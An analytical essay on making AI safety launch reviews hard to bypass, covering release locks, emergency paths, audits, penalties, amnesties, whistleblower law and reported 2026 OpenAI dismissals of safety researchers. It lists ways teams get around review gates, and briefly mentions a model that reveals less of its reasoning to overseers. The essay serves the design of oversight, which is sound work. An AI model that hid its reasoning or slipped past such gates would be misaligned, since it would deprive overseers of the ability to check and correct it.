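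Later research had similar findings. Forrester's *The New Change Management* reports that sending every change to a board did not correlate with better availability or fewer failures, although effective change management in general correlated strongly with availability. Puppet's *2020 State of DevOps Report* linked effective change management to automation and less rigid approval. Puppet sells automation software and Google Cloud sells tools for releasing software, so both have a commercial interest in that result.

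None of these surveys shows that boards cause poor performance. DORA observes that organisations often add approvals after failed releases, so some teams will have a board because they were already performing poorly. In DORA's *Accelerate* (2018), manual approval also doesn't rise steadily as performance falls. The best teams handled 10 per cent of their change approvals manually, medium performers 75 per cent and low performers 40 per cent. About 5 per cent of teams released rarely and cautiously, and they reported that 16–30 per cent of their changes failed, compared with 46–60 per cent among low performers, though they took one to six months to recover from a failure. The best teams released several times a day and had fewer failures than either group.

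The most important finding for an AI safety team is that outside approval didn't reduce failures, but the surveys were badly suited to testing this for rare, severe harms. DORA counted a change as failed if it degraded the service and someone had to fix it. That definition can miss an assistant showing one customer's data to another, because the service may still run perfectly. Respondents also chose their failure rate from six bands, the lowest being 0–15 per cent. If review halved severe failures from one launch in 1,000 to one in 2,000, every respondent would still choose the same band. The invented developer wouldn't notice either, because with 150 launches a year it would go from one severe failure about every seven years to one about every 13.

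Quick recovery also helps less when the harm is permanent. A team can restore a crashed website in an hour, but it can't take back private messages that strangers have read. And a safety specialist who spends a week attacking a model gives the team new evidence, while a board that reads a summary of a software change usually doesn't. The surveys are a good reason to make the rules clear and not to send every change to outsiders, but they provide little evidence about whether experts should examine dangerous launches.

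### Google's launch engineers

Google set up a full-time team in 2004 to check that new products could handle their traffic. Google's *Reliable Product Launches at Scale* describes how these launch coordination engineers advised teams and signed off on launches. They had learned that engineers tend to sidestep a process they find burdensome or pointless, especially close to a deadline. The team averaged five people, one of whom handled 350 launches in three and a half years, or about two a week.

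Their main tool was a checklist that paired each question with something the team could do. For example, if users might abuse a service, the checklist included limiting how often each person could use it, along with the name of a shared system that did this. Such lists tend to grow, and at one point adding a question required a vice-president's approval. Google later required a justification for each question, ideally a past launch disaster, and someone went through the whole list once or twice a year to remove outdated questions. Some of the harms an AI developer worries about haven't happened yet, so it would have to accept other justifications, such as a failed safety test or a near miss.

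Google also answered many questions in advance by building shared infrastructure. The checklist's long sections on limiting traffic shrank to a single instruction to use a particular system. Other shared tools released a new feature to a small share of users and withdrew it if it failed. Google made these tools robust enough that teams could usually use them without a launch engineer.

The invented developer could do the same with a mail connector that always asks the customer before it sends anything. A team that uses the connector would answer one question about e-mail instead of the 20 it would face if it built its own, so the safe design would also be the quicker one. However, a fault in the connector would affect every product that uses it, so reviewers should examine it more closely than any single launch.

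Launch engineers spent most of their time consulting with development teams, according to Google's *The Evolving SRE Engagement Model*. Early advice can save a team more time than a faster final decision. An engineer who learns in week two that reviewers won't accept memories shared between users can revise a diagram instead of changing the product in week 20.

Launches that were unlikely to cause trouble got an almost trivial checklist. A feature qualified, for instance, if it needed no new server programs and would raise traffic by less than 10 per cent. By 2008, these launches made up 30 per cent of reviews. If the same share of the invented developer's 235 launches took a tenth of the usual effort, the total work would equal about 172 full reviews. The developer would then need 14 per cent more reviewing capacity, instead of 57 per cent more. Demand may keep growing, though. TechTarget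 reported that DORA's 2025 survey no longer linked AI coding tools to slower delivery but still linked them to less stable software, so reviewers could face both more changes and more faults.

Google later turned the checklist into a self-service tool that other teams reused (Kirsch, 2017, *Reliable Launches at Scale*). But the company admits that its efforts to limit bureaucracy were not enough, and that by 2009 the difficulty of launching a small new service there "had become a legend".

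This is Google's own account, and it gives no figure for launches that skipped review. It also concerns reliability, where reviewers and product teams want much the same thing, because neither wants a launch to crash. A safety reviewer may ask a team to give up a feature that works well and customers like, and better checklists would not remove that conflict.

### Rules redesigned around workarounds

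Google's engineers improved their process by watching where launches got stuck. *"Shadow security" as a tool for the learning organization* (2015), a follow-up to the shadow security study, used interviews at a different organisation to look for similar lessons in broken security rules. It identified more security practices that employees had devised themselves, and showed how a company could turn them into official measures that protect it without stopping people's work.

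Kirlappos's thesis developed a structured process for fitting security around productive work. The process includes consulting employees on security decisions, giving them a part in making those decisions, and training junior and middle managers. The thesis also proposed metrics for judging whether a change had helped, and described an attempt to apply the process in one organisation. Such an attempt can show whether a redesign is practical and what gets in its way, but measuring how much rule-breaking it prevents would require comparing similar groups with and without the new rules.

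The method transfers fairly easily to launch review. Suppose the invented developer finds that several teams test their own models over a weekend because they don't want to wait 15 days for a review. The review department could give every team its standard tests, accept the results as part of the review, and have a specialist repeat a few of the tests and try some attacks of her own. This keeps the useful work the teams were already doing and adds the independent check it lacked.

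Some workarounds contain nothing worth keeping. A team that suspects its product has new powers but ticks "no" on the form saves time only by withholding what reviewers need to know. The department can still ask why an honest answer causes such a long delay. If "yes" always triggers the full 15-day review, even for a power the customer has to confirm each time, a shorter review for that case might lead more teams to answer truthfully.

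### A release system that checks for a review

A written rule works only if people follow it or somebody notices when they don't. Swedbank had documented controls on software changes, but after an outage its regulator found that "none of the bank's control mechanisms were able to capture the deviation", according to High Scalability's *The Swedbank Outage shows that Change Controls don't work* (2023). High Scalability takes this as evidence that change controls do little to reduce risk. The finding also supports using software to enforce controls.

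At the invented developer, a release control could work like this for an assistant that will send customers' e-mail:

1. The team registers the change. An automatic comparison of permissions finds the new power to send e-mail and opens a review.
2. A reviewer approves the launch, and the review system creates a numbered record. It states the exact model version, the permissions, the maximum number of users, any conditions and an end date. The product team can read the record but can't create or edit one.
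3. The team enters the review number when it asks the release system to turn the feature on. The system compares the record with what the team is trying to release, and refuses if the model, the permissions or the number of users don't match.
4. The system checks again whenever someone adds users, grants a permission or replaces the model. If the record allows 20,000 users, user 20,001 doesn't get the feature.

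The servers that run models for staff can make the same check, so a new model can't do real work inside the company before its internal review.

If no lock blocks unreviewed releases, a team can avoid review by saying nothing, and an investigator may never learn whether it knew review was required. A lock means that somebody has to borrow an approval, invent an emergency or disable a check to avoid review. The company is more likely to detect these acts, which makes avoiding review riskier, and they are harder to explain as mistakes. Honest teams also benefit, because a blocked release alerts them to a review they had forgotten.

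The company also needs an emergency path, so that nobody has to wait three days to fix an assistant that is leaking customers' data. The engineer on duty and someone from outside the team could jointly authorise a release for 72 hours, but only to repair, restrict or switch off something that is already running. The system would notify the reviewers immediately, and within five working days one of them would check whether the emergency was real and whether the repair is safe to keep.

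If a reviewer hasn't approved the repair or agreed to an extension after 72 hours, the system should switch the whole feature off, because restoring the previous version would bring back the leak. DORA's *Streamlining change approval* recommends making the ordinary process fast and reliable enough to handle emergencies. That may be impossible for a full safety review, but the closer a company gets to it, the fewer excuses teams have for using the emergency path.

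### How teams can get past the lock

The simplest way to get past a release lock is to enter the review number of another launch. This works if the release system checks only that the number exists, so the review record has to state the model, permissions and users, and the system has to compare them with the launch. But if the match must be exact, a team that retrains its model every week needs a new approval for each version. Teams will then ask for approvals that cover a whole family of models, and a broad enough approval makes the lock useless. A compromise is to let an updated model through if it passes a fixed set of tests and scores close to the last version that reviewers fully examined.

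Teams can also get around review by repeatedly declaring emergencies. In *Implementing technology change*, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) analysed more than a million software changes that financial firms made in 2019. Emergency changes made up 3–5 per cent of the total, but almost 20 per cent at some firms. Such a high share might suggest abuse, although the FCA also observed a link between emergency changes and old technology, which may break more often. Only 1.5 per cent of emergency changes caused a new incident, compared with 1.6 per cent of all changes. The emergency figure may be too low, because an incident was often already open and firms may not have recorded a second one.

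Reviewers should therefore read the details of emergencies as well as count them. They should talk to the team when a repair adds a feature, when there is a third extension, or when a run of emergencies occurs in the week before a product announcement. Limiting the number of emergencies would be a mistake, because a team that had reached the limit might leave a dangerous fault in place.

A release system also can't control what doesn't pass through it. Third parties did more than 30 per cent of the development work at the firms the FCA studied, and most of the firms didn't track third-party changes. An AI developer has the same problem if a supplier replaces a model without changing its name. The developer can ask for a fixed version in the contract and run the same tests every day to detect changes. For its own models, it can keep the files encrypted and issue the key only to a server with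 a valid review record.

Finally, somebody has to be able to repair the release system, and that person can turn off the check. The company can require two administrators from different departments to turn it off together, alert the head of review when they do, and keep the log where neither administrator can edit it. The review department can also try once a month to release a harmless test feature without a review record, to see whether the check blocks it.

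A chief executive could still order both administrators to open the lock, but he would need their cooperation and would leave a record. That would be closer to an open override, which the board can ask about.

### Telling a fast review from a lax one

The main objection to making review easy to pass through is that it will become a formality. The FCA's data give this some support. Change advisory boards approved more than 90 per cent of the major changes they reviewed, and some boards rejected none in 2019. Major changes still caused incidents 3.8 per cent of the time, more than twice the rate for all changes.

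But these were the formal boards that DORA blames for slow delivery, so a slow process evidently doesn't guarantee refusals. The approval rate doesn't prove that the boards were useless, either. Teams may have fixed their worst faults because they knew a board would review their work, and major changes are probably riskier anyway.

Much of the time a review takes may also be spent waiting. If a 15-day review at the invented developer consists of two days of work and 13 days in a queue, the department could cut it to three days without examining anything less carefully. It should record working time and waiting time separately. If the two days of work become two hours, the objection that faster reviews are less careful is probably right, unless better tools or a simpler launch explain the difference.

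Four other measures help to distinguish speed from laxity.

| Measure | If reviewers are faster but as strict | If reviewers have become lax |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | Steady among launches of similar risk | Fall even for risky launches |
| Conditions imposed | Still change how products work | Become rarer, or ask only for vague promises |
| Harms found after approval | No increase | Increase, especially of kinds that reviewers used to catch |
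| Time to first answer | Falls because the queue is shorter | Falls because reviewers read less |

The refusal rate can fall even when reviewers keep the same standards. Suppose the developer used to refuse 15 of 150 launches, or 10 per cent, and a faster review then brings in 85 harmless launches that teams used to keep away. If the reviewers refuse the same 15, the rate drops to about 6 per cent, so the department has to compare refusal rates among launches of similar risk. Refusals can also fall because early advice has persuaded teams to drop bad ideas before they apply. To see this, the department would have to record the designs that teams changed or abandoned after talking to a specialist.

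Time to first answer is easy to manipulate. A department can lower it by sending an automatic reply or asking a trivial question. Only an answer that lets the product team act should count, such as an approval, a refusal with reasons or a specific request for a test. The slowest tenth of reviews matters as well as the average, because engineers will remember the colleague who waited two months.

Harms found after approval are the most relevant measure and the slowest to give a clear result. If three approved launches a year turn out to be harmful on average, chance alone would produce six or more in about one year in 12. A doubling in the first year after a reform would justify a close look at those six launches, but would not show that the reform had failed. The developer might see no cases of the rarest and worst harms under either a strict or a lax review, so it would have to rely on smaller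 faults of the same kind, such as an assistant that tried to send private data to the wrong person and failed.

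## Penalties, amnesties and protection for people who report

Some teams will avoid safety review even when it is quick and the release system blocks most ways around it, so the company has to decide how to treat the teams it catches. A harsh penalty might deter other teams, or it might lead them to write less down. Many cases come to light only because somebody involved mentions them, and people will mention less if they expect a colleague to lose her job.

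### Announced audits of village roads

The best experiment on deterrence, Olken's *Monitoring Corruption* (2007), covered 608 Indonesian villages that were each about to surface a road with public money, typically about $8,800. Government auditors normally visited about 4 per cent of such projects. In a randomly chosen group of villages, officials learned before work began that the auditors would certainly come and would read their findings aloud at an open village meeting.

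To measure theft, engineers dug samples out of the finished roads and asked local suppliers about prices and villagers about wages. They compared what each road should have cost with what the village claimed to have spent. In villages that were not promised an audit, 27.7 per cent of road spending was missing, compared with 19.2 per cent in audited villages. Olken's other estimates vary, but he puts the reduction at about eight percentage points. The reduction was as large in villages that auditors visited only after construction as in those they also visited during it, so the threat of an audit probably mattered more than anything the auditors corrected.

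Nearly a fifth of the money still disappeared in villages where officials knew an audit was coming. The auditors reported a fault in 90 per cent of villages, but most were procedural faults, such as missing receipts, that rarely prove theft. Where the village head faced re-election within two years, the estimated loss in audited villages was only about 6 per cent. Officials apparently took a guaranteed audit more seriously when they had something to lose from it.

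Some of the misconduct may also have shifted to hiring. Auditors checked the accounts and the road, but not who got the jobs. In audited villages, relatives of the project's head were 14 percentage points more likely to do paid work on the road than in other villages, and relatives of village officials were eight points more likely. Olken found no similar increase for villagers with many other social ties, which counts against the explanation that officials hired relatives because they trusted them to build a better road. He still calls the evidence of nepotism suggestive rather than definitive.

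An AI company should expect the same. If teams at the invented developer know that auditors will compare their scope declarations with changes in permissions, a team might stop making false declarations and move the work to an outside supplier instead. The developer could announce that every team will be audited, but choose some of the checks at random after the work is finished.

### Controls and fines that backfired

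In a laboratory experiment published in 2006, Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld found that people can give less when they are required to give a minimum. They paired people as "agents" and "principals". The agent had 120 points and could give up any number of them, and the principal received two points for each one. Before the agent chose, the principal could impose a minimum. Agents gave up 17.5 points on average when principals imposed a minimum of ten, and 23 when principals chose not to impose it. Many agents took the minimum as a sign of distrust. With a minimum of 20 points, the difference almost vanished because the rule forced the least generous agents to give more.

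A safety reviewer relies on engineers' goodwill to hear about doubts that no form asks for. If she starts demanding a screenshot of every test, engineers may comply but stop volunteering their doubts.

Fines can have a similar effect. In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) recorded how many parents collected their children late from ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. After four weeks, six randomly chosen centres began to fine parents 10 shekels, then about $2.70, for each child they collected more than ten minutes late. The centres dropped the fine 12 weeks later.

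| Late arrivals per centre per week | Before the fine | During the fine | After the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Gneezy and Rustichini suggest that parents had not known what would happen if they were often late, and learned from the fine the worst they could expect. Parents might also have stopped feeling guilty once they were paying. A babysitter in Israel earned 15–20 shekels an hour, so the fine was about the price of half an hour of babysitting, and parents rarely came more than half an hour late.

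The result comes from ten centres in one part of one city, and Gneezy and Rustichini don't claim that every fine works this way. They expected that a very large fine would have stopped parents from coming late. Two decades later, other researchers described a similar day-care centre to people in online surveys. Respondents said they would be late less often under a fine and would return to their earlier behaviour once it ended. People may not predict their own behaviour well, but these answers are a reason not to assume that fines usually backfire.

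A developer that publishes a small penalty for skipping review risks having teams plan to pay it. If the developer charged a team's budget $50,000 for each launch that skipped review, a manager who expected a 15-day review to cost $300,000 could budget for the charge instead. The developer should still require any team it catches to go through the review.

### Whether certainty matters more than severity

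People seem to respond more to the chance of detection than to the size of the penalty, even though doubling either would deter a team equally if it decided purely by expected value. The criminologist Daniel Nagin concluded in a 2013 review that the evidence for a deterrent effect is much more consistent for the certainty of punishment than for its severity.

Research on security rules at work is less clear. *A Meta-Analysis of Deterrence Theory in Information Security Policy Compliance Research* (Trang and Brendel, 2019) found that sanctions have an effect overall, but that the effect depends on the context. Deterrence predicted malicious behaviour better than other violations. Another meta-analysis, *Validating a Control-Based Model of Information Security Policy Compliance*, found that informal social controls and employees' self-control did more for compliance than formal controls such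 as monitoring and deterrence. Most of this research is correlational. Employees who care about security may both follow the rules and believe that the company punishes people who don't.

Harsher penalties can also make detection less likely. Suppose the invented developer doubles its penalty from $250,000 to $500,000, and half of the colleagues who would have reported a skipped review keep quiet because they don't want to ruin anybody's career. If detection depends on those reports, the expected penalty stays the same, but the developer learns of only half as many unreviewed launches.

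### Why the experiments disagree

The certainty of being caught can't explain why audits worked in Indonesia and fines failed in Haifa, because the Haifa parents also knew that the staff would notice. The size of the loss probably explains part of the difference, since village officials risked public shame and perhaps an election, while parents risked only a small fine.

People's behaviour before the penalty also differed. The officials who stole money already knew it was wrong, so the audit had little goodwill to destroy. Most parents came on time without a fine, and the agents in the laboratory were giving away points voluntarily. When people are already cooperating, a penalty or a control can change how they understand their situation, and they may then do only what they must.

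Later experiments suggest that people react less badly to control they consider legitimate, for instance because it doesn't single them out. Random audits that include the chief executive's favourite project should therefore cause less resentment than auditing only the teams that reviewers distrust.

A product team may resemble either group. An engineer who misread an ambiguous rule was trying to cooperate, and fining her might teach her to ask fewer questions. A manager who lied about a model's permissions wasn't trying to cooperate, so being lenient with him preserves no goodwill. A developer needs to respond differently to these two cases, even though both launches lacked a review.

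### A graded response

| What happened | What the company does | What it has to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Honest error | Sends the launch to review and fixes the form or the training | The launch met the criteria |
| Past launch declared during an amnesty | Sends it to review, with no penalty for having skipped it | The declaration is complete and true |
| The same error again after a correction | Moves the team's scope decisions to someone outside it for a year | Someone explained the first error to the team |
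| False statement to a reviewer or auditor | Disciplines the person who made it or ordered it | The person knew it was false |

The company should record honest errors, because if ten teams make the same mistake, the rule is probably unclear. It should also switch off a dangerous feature immediately, whoever was at fault. Teams may see this as a punishment, so the company should explain the decision in terms of the risk to users.

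Taking away a team's right to classify its own changes is a mild penalty that makes detection much more likely. A team at the invented developer makes about 25 changes a year, so someone outside the team could classify them all in about four hours, at ten minutes each. But the developer shouldn't impose this penalty merely because a team has made two mistakes. If each team declares 21 changes out of scope a year and 5 per cent of declarations are wrong, 28 per cent of equally careful teams, or 11 of the developer's 40, would make at least two mistakes by chance. A repeated error after somebody has explained the rule is better evidence of a problem.

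Discipline for a false statement should reach the manager who asked for it as well as the engineer who wrote it. Discipline also requires proof of what they knew, which the company will often lack. In doubtful cases, the company can have someone else make the team's scope decisions, which protects users without accusing anyone of lying. The company should threaten only penalties it would impose on its best engineer, since staff soon learn which threats are empty.

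### What aviation reporting forgives

Pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics in the United States can report unsafe events to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. The FAA, which regulates aviation, pays for the system, but NASA has run it since 1976 because people were more likely to confide in an agency that couldn't punish them. NASA removes the details that identify the reporter, then returns the part of the form with their name as proof that they reported.

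If the FAA learns of the violation in some other way, the reporter can use that proof to avoid a fine or the suspension of a licence. The conditions are strict:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It didn't involve a crime or an accident, or show that the person was unqualified.
- The FAA has not found the person in violation in the previous five years.
- The person sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of when they learned or should have learned of it.

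The FAA can still record the violation, but it gives up the penalty in exchange for information it probably wouldn't otherwise get. NASA passes reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities with the names attached.

These rules would give no immunity to a team that deliberately avoided review, so an amnesty for past circumvention is more generous than aviation's rule. The reason to offer one is that an unreviewed AI product may still be running, and a company may reasonably prefer finding it to punishing the people who made it.

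The invented developer could offer a 60-day amnesty for teams to declare past launches that skipped a required review. The amnesty would cover the skipped review and any false scope declaration that went with it. It would exclude crimes, harm to users that the team knew about and hid, anything auditors had already found, and lies in the new declaration. The developer would still have to make any reports it owes to a regulator.

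Whether a team accepts an amnesty depends on what it expects to lose by declaring and by staying silent. Suppose a caught team loses $500,000 and the chance of detection is 5 per cent, so silence costs $25,000 on average. Declaring causes no delay if the feature can stay on during the review, but reviewers may withdraw it. For a $4 million feature, a 1 per cent chance of withdrawal costs $40,000 on average, so declaring is better for the team only if the chance of detection exceeds 8 per cent. With a 10 per cent chance of withdrawal, the average cost is $400,000, and the chance of detection would have to exceed 80 per cent.

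An amnesty alone would therefore lead teams to declare few launches, most of them harmless. The developer could encourage more declarations by announcing that audits will start the day after the amnesty ends, and by giving teams time to repair a declared feature before reviewers decide whether to withdraw it. Features too dangerous to leave running would not get this time.

The declarations also need reviewers. If teams made 85 launches a year without review for three years and then declared half of them, the department would receive about 128 declarations, or ten months' work. It should first read a short description of each launch, then begin its reviews with those that let a model act without a person's approval.

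The developer should hold the amnesty only once, because teams that expect another can delay reporting until then. Afterwards it could adopt a permanent rule like aviation's, under which a team that reports an inadvertent mistake within ten days faces no penalty. Someone outside the product divisions should receive the reports. The number of reports won't measure how many launches bypass review, since it also depends on how much staff trust the promise of no penalty.

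### When an executive goes around the gate

Managers normally penalize the people below them, so penalties don't work well against the person at the top. The head of safety may have no way to discipline a chief executive who claims an exemption that nobody granted, as Murati said Altman did at OpenAI. Even complaining may be risky if the chief executive decides the head of safety's pay.

The head of the safety team needs direct access to the board. A committee of non-executive directors could meet her every quarter without management present, and she should be able to call its chair at any time. The committee should also have to approve her dismissal and her pay. The meetings should be regular because requesting a special one amounts to making an accusation. OpenAI's directors learned about Microsoft's test in India from a chance remark after a meeting, and regular meetings like these would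 have given them a better way to find out.

Under Anthropic's October 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy, staff could anonymously report breaches to the officer in charge of the policy. Anthropic also promised a way to take reports about that officer's conduct to the board.

The head of safety also needs authority to stop a launch before the board meets. At the invented developer, she could suspend a review record, and the release system would block the launch. The chief executive could appeal to the committee, which would have to decide within three working days. An unnecessary stop would cost the team at most $60,000 in delay, while a wrongly permitted launch might do irreversible harm. If she used the power every week, the committee would see that from the appeals it decided and could replace her.

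In September 2024, OpenAI gave its board's Safety and Security Committee the power to delay a release. That power works only if directors know about the launch and are willing to oppose management. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but he returned within days, after most of the staff threatened to leave. Directors would find it easier to stop one launch than to remove a popular chief executive, which is a reason to give them power over launches and have them use it early.

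### Whom SB 53 protects

Staff who report a senior person may need protection from outside the company. California's SB 53 forbids developers of frontier models from retaliating against certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe the danger or breach exists, and can report it to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over them, or a colleague also covered by the act who can investigate or correct the problem.

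If an employee sues and shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. This helps employees because employers seldom admit to retaliation. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, update the person who made the report every month and inform directors every quarter. If a report accuses an officer or director, the company must leave that person out of the quarterly updates.

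The whistleblower protections in California's SB 53 cover employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so a product engineer who knows that her team skipped a review may not qualify. She might instead rely on the state's older whistleblower law, which covers employees in general who report a breach of the law. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own safety frameworks, so skipping a review that a developer committed to in its framework could be such a breach.

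SB 53 also doesn't list outside evaluators among the people staff can safely report to. A company can fill both gaps with a written policy that protects every employee and names the evaluators they may talk to.

An anonymous channel for reporting skipped reviews should not belong to the managers whose launches people would be reporting. In some of the Indonesian villages, Olken tested anonymous comment forms as well as audits. Villagers returned about 140 forms before each meeting, but on average the forms did little to reduce missing money. They helped only where schools handed them out instead of the village government, whose members could give them to their supporters.

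### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI's dismissal of three safety employees, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, on 1 October 2026 shows how hard it can be to tell whether people were dismissed for breaching confidentiality or in retaliation. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Balesni had been campaigning inside the company for an agreement among AI developers to keep their models' written reasoning readable, and had discussed it with a board member.

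The inquiry began with a press leak, according to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times. On 1 September, The Information published a claim that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI's security staff later called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of those called in had used disappearing messages with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher whom METR had hired to help with its investigation. Balesni said the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker, which Greenblatt denies.

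OpenAI first said it had fired the three safety researchers because they "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (Geo News, *OpenAI firings*, 2026). On 9 October it added that its investigation had found a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers had described in public. It said that the firings had nothing to do with raising safety concerns and that it had never fired anyone for doing so, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*. It didn't say what the information was.

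The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company. Korbak wrote that "talking to METR was my job" and that OpenAI told him only verbally that he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, as quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni said OpenAI told him that he had been "speaking too much to third party safety organizations", according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Wang said the reason she heard was that she had repeatedly opened an executive's e-mail. She said she had asked OpenAI to remove her access almost a year earlier, and that she had opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once. An OpenAI spokeswoman told the Journal that the access itself wasn't the problem, which makes Wang's dismissal harder for outsiders to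 understand.

OpenAI was investigating a real leak. It said staff weren't allowed to use Signal, the messaging app, for this work, although that wasn't the only reason it dismissed the three researchers. Disappearing messages also destroy evidence that could clear somebody. But many people in the industry use them as an ordinary precaution, and no published evidence shows that any of the three was the source of the leak. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, OpenAI dismissed another researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, over an alleged leak in 2024, and he too said he had shared only a harmless document.

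In the opinion piece *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch and two co-authors (2026) argue that OpenAI promised to share information with evaluators and then dismissed people for reportedly doing so. They help AI whistleblowers, so they aren't neutral. A company can also open some records to evaluators and keep its model designs secret without contradicting itself. Their criticism is stronger if OpenAI never told Korbak clearly where the limit was. He has since called for explicit rules on how staff may deal with auditors.

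The three feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to pull back from METR. OpenAI's November agreement with METR is narrow, but it shows that the company didn't end the relationship.

Korbak and Balesni both say that their former colleagues are now afraid to speak. These reports are second-hand, and staff who aren't afraid have little reason to contact either man. Still, the dismissals could discourage reporting even if OpenAI's reasons were good, because employees saw three safety researchers leave and can't see the evidence against them. The dispute is about contact with outsiders, so it is weaker evidence of whether an engineer would tell OpenAI's own reviewers that a launch had skipped their review.

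OpenAI could check its records for an effect by comparing the number of internal reports before and after October, and the share made anonymously. If it normally received 12 reports a quarter, a drop to six or fewer would happen by chance about once in 22 quarters. A rise in the anonymous share would be a further sign of fear. A fall in reports alone could also mean that fewer things had gone wrong, and OpenAI would need an independent audit of its launches to tell the difference.
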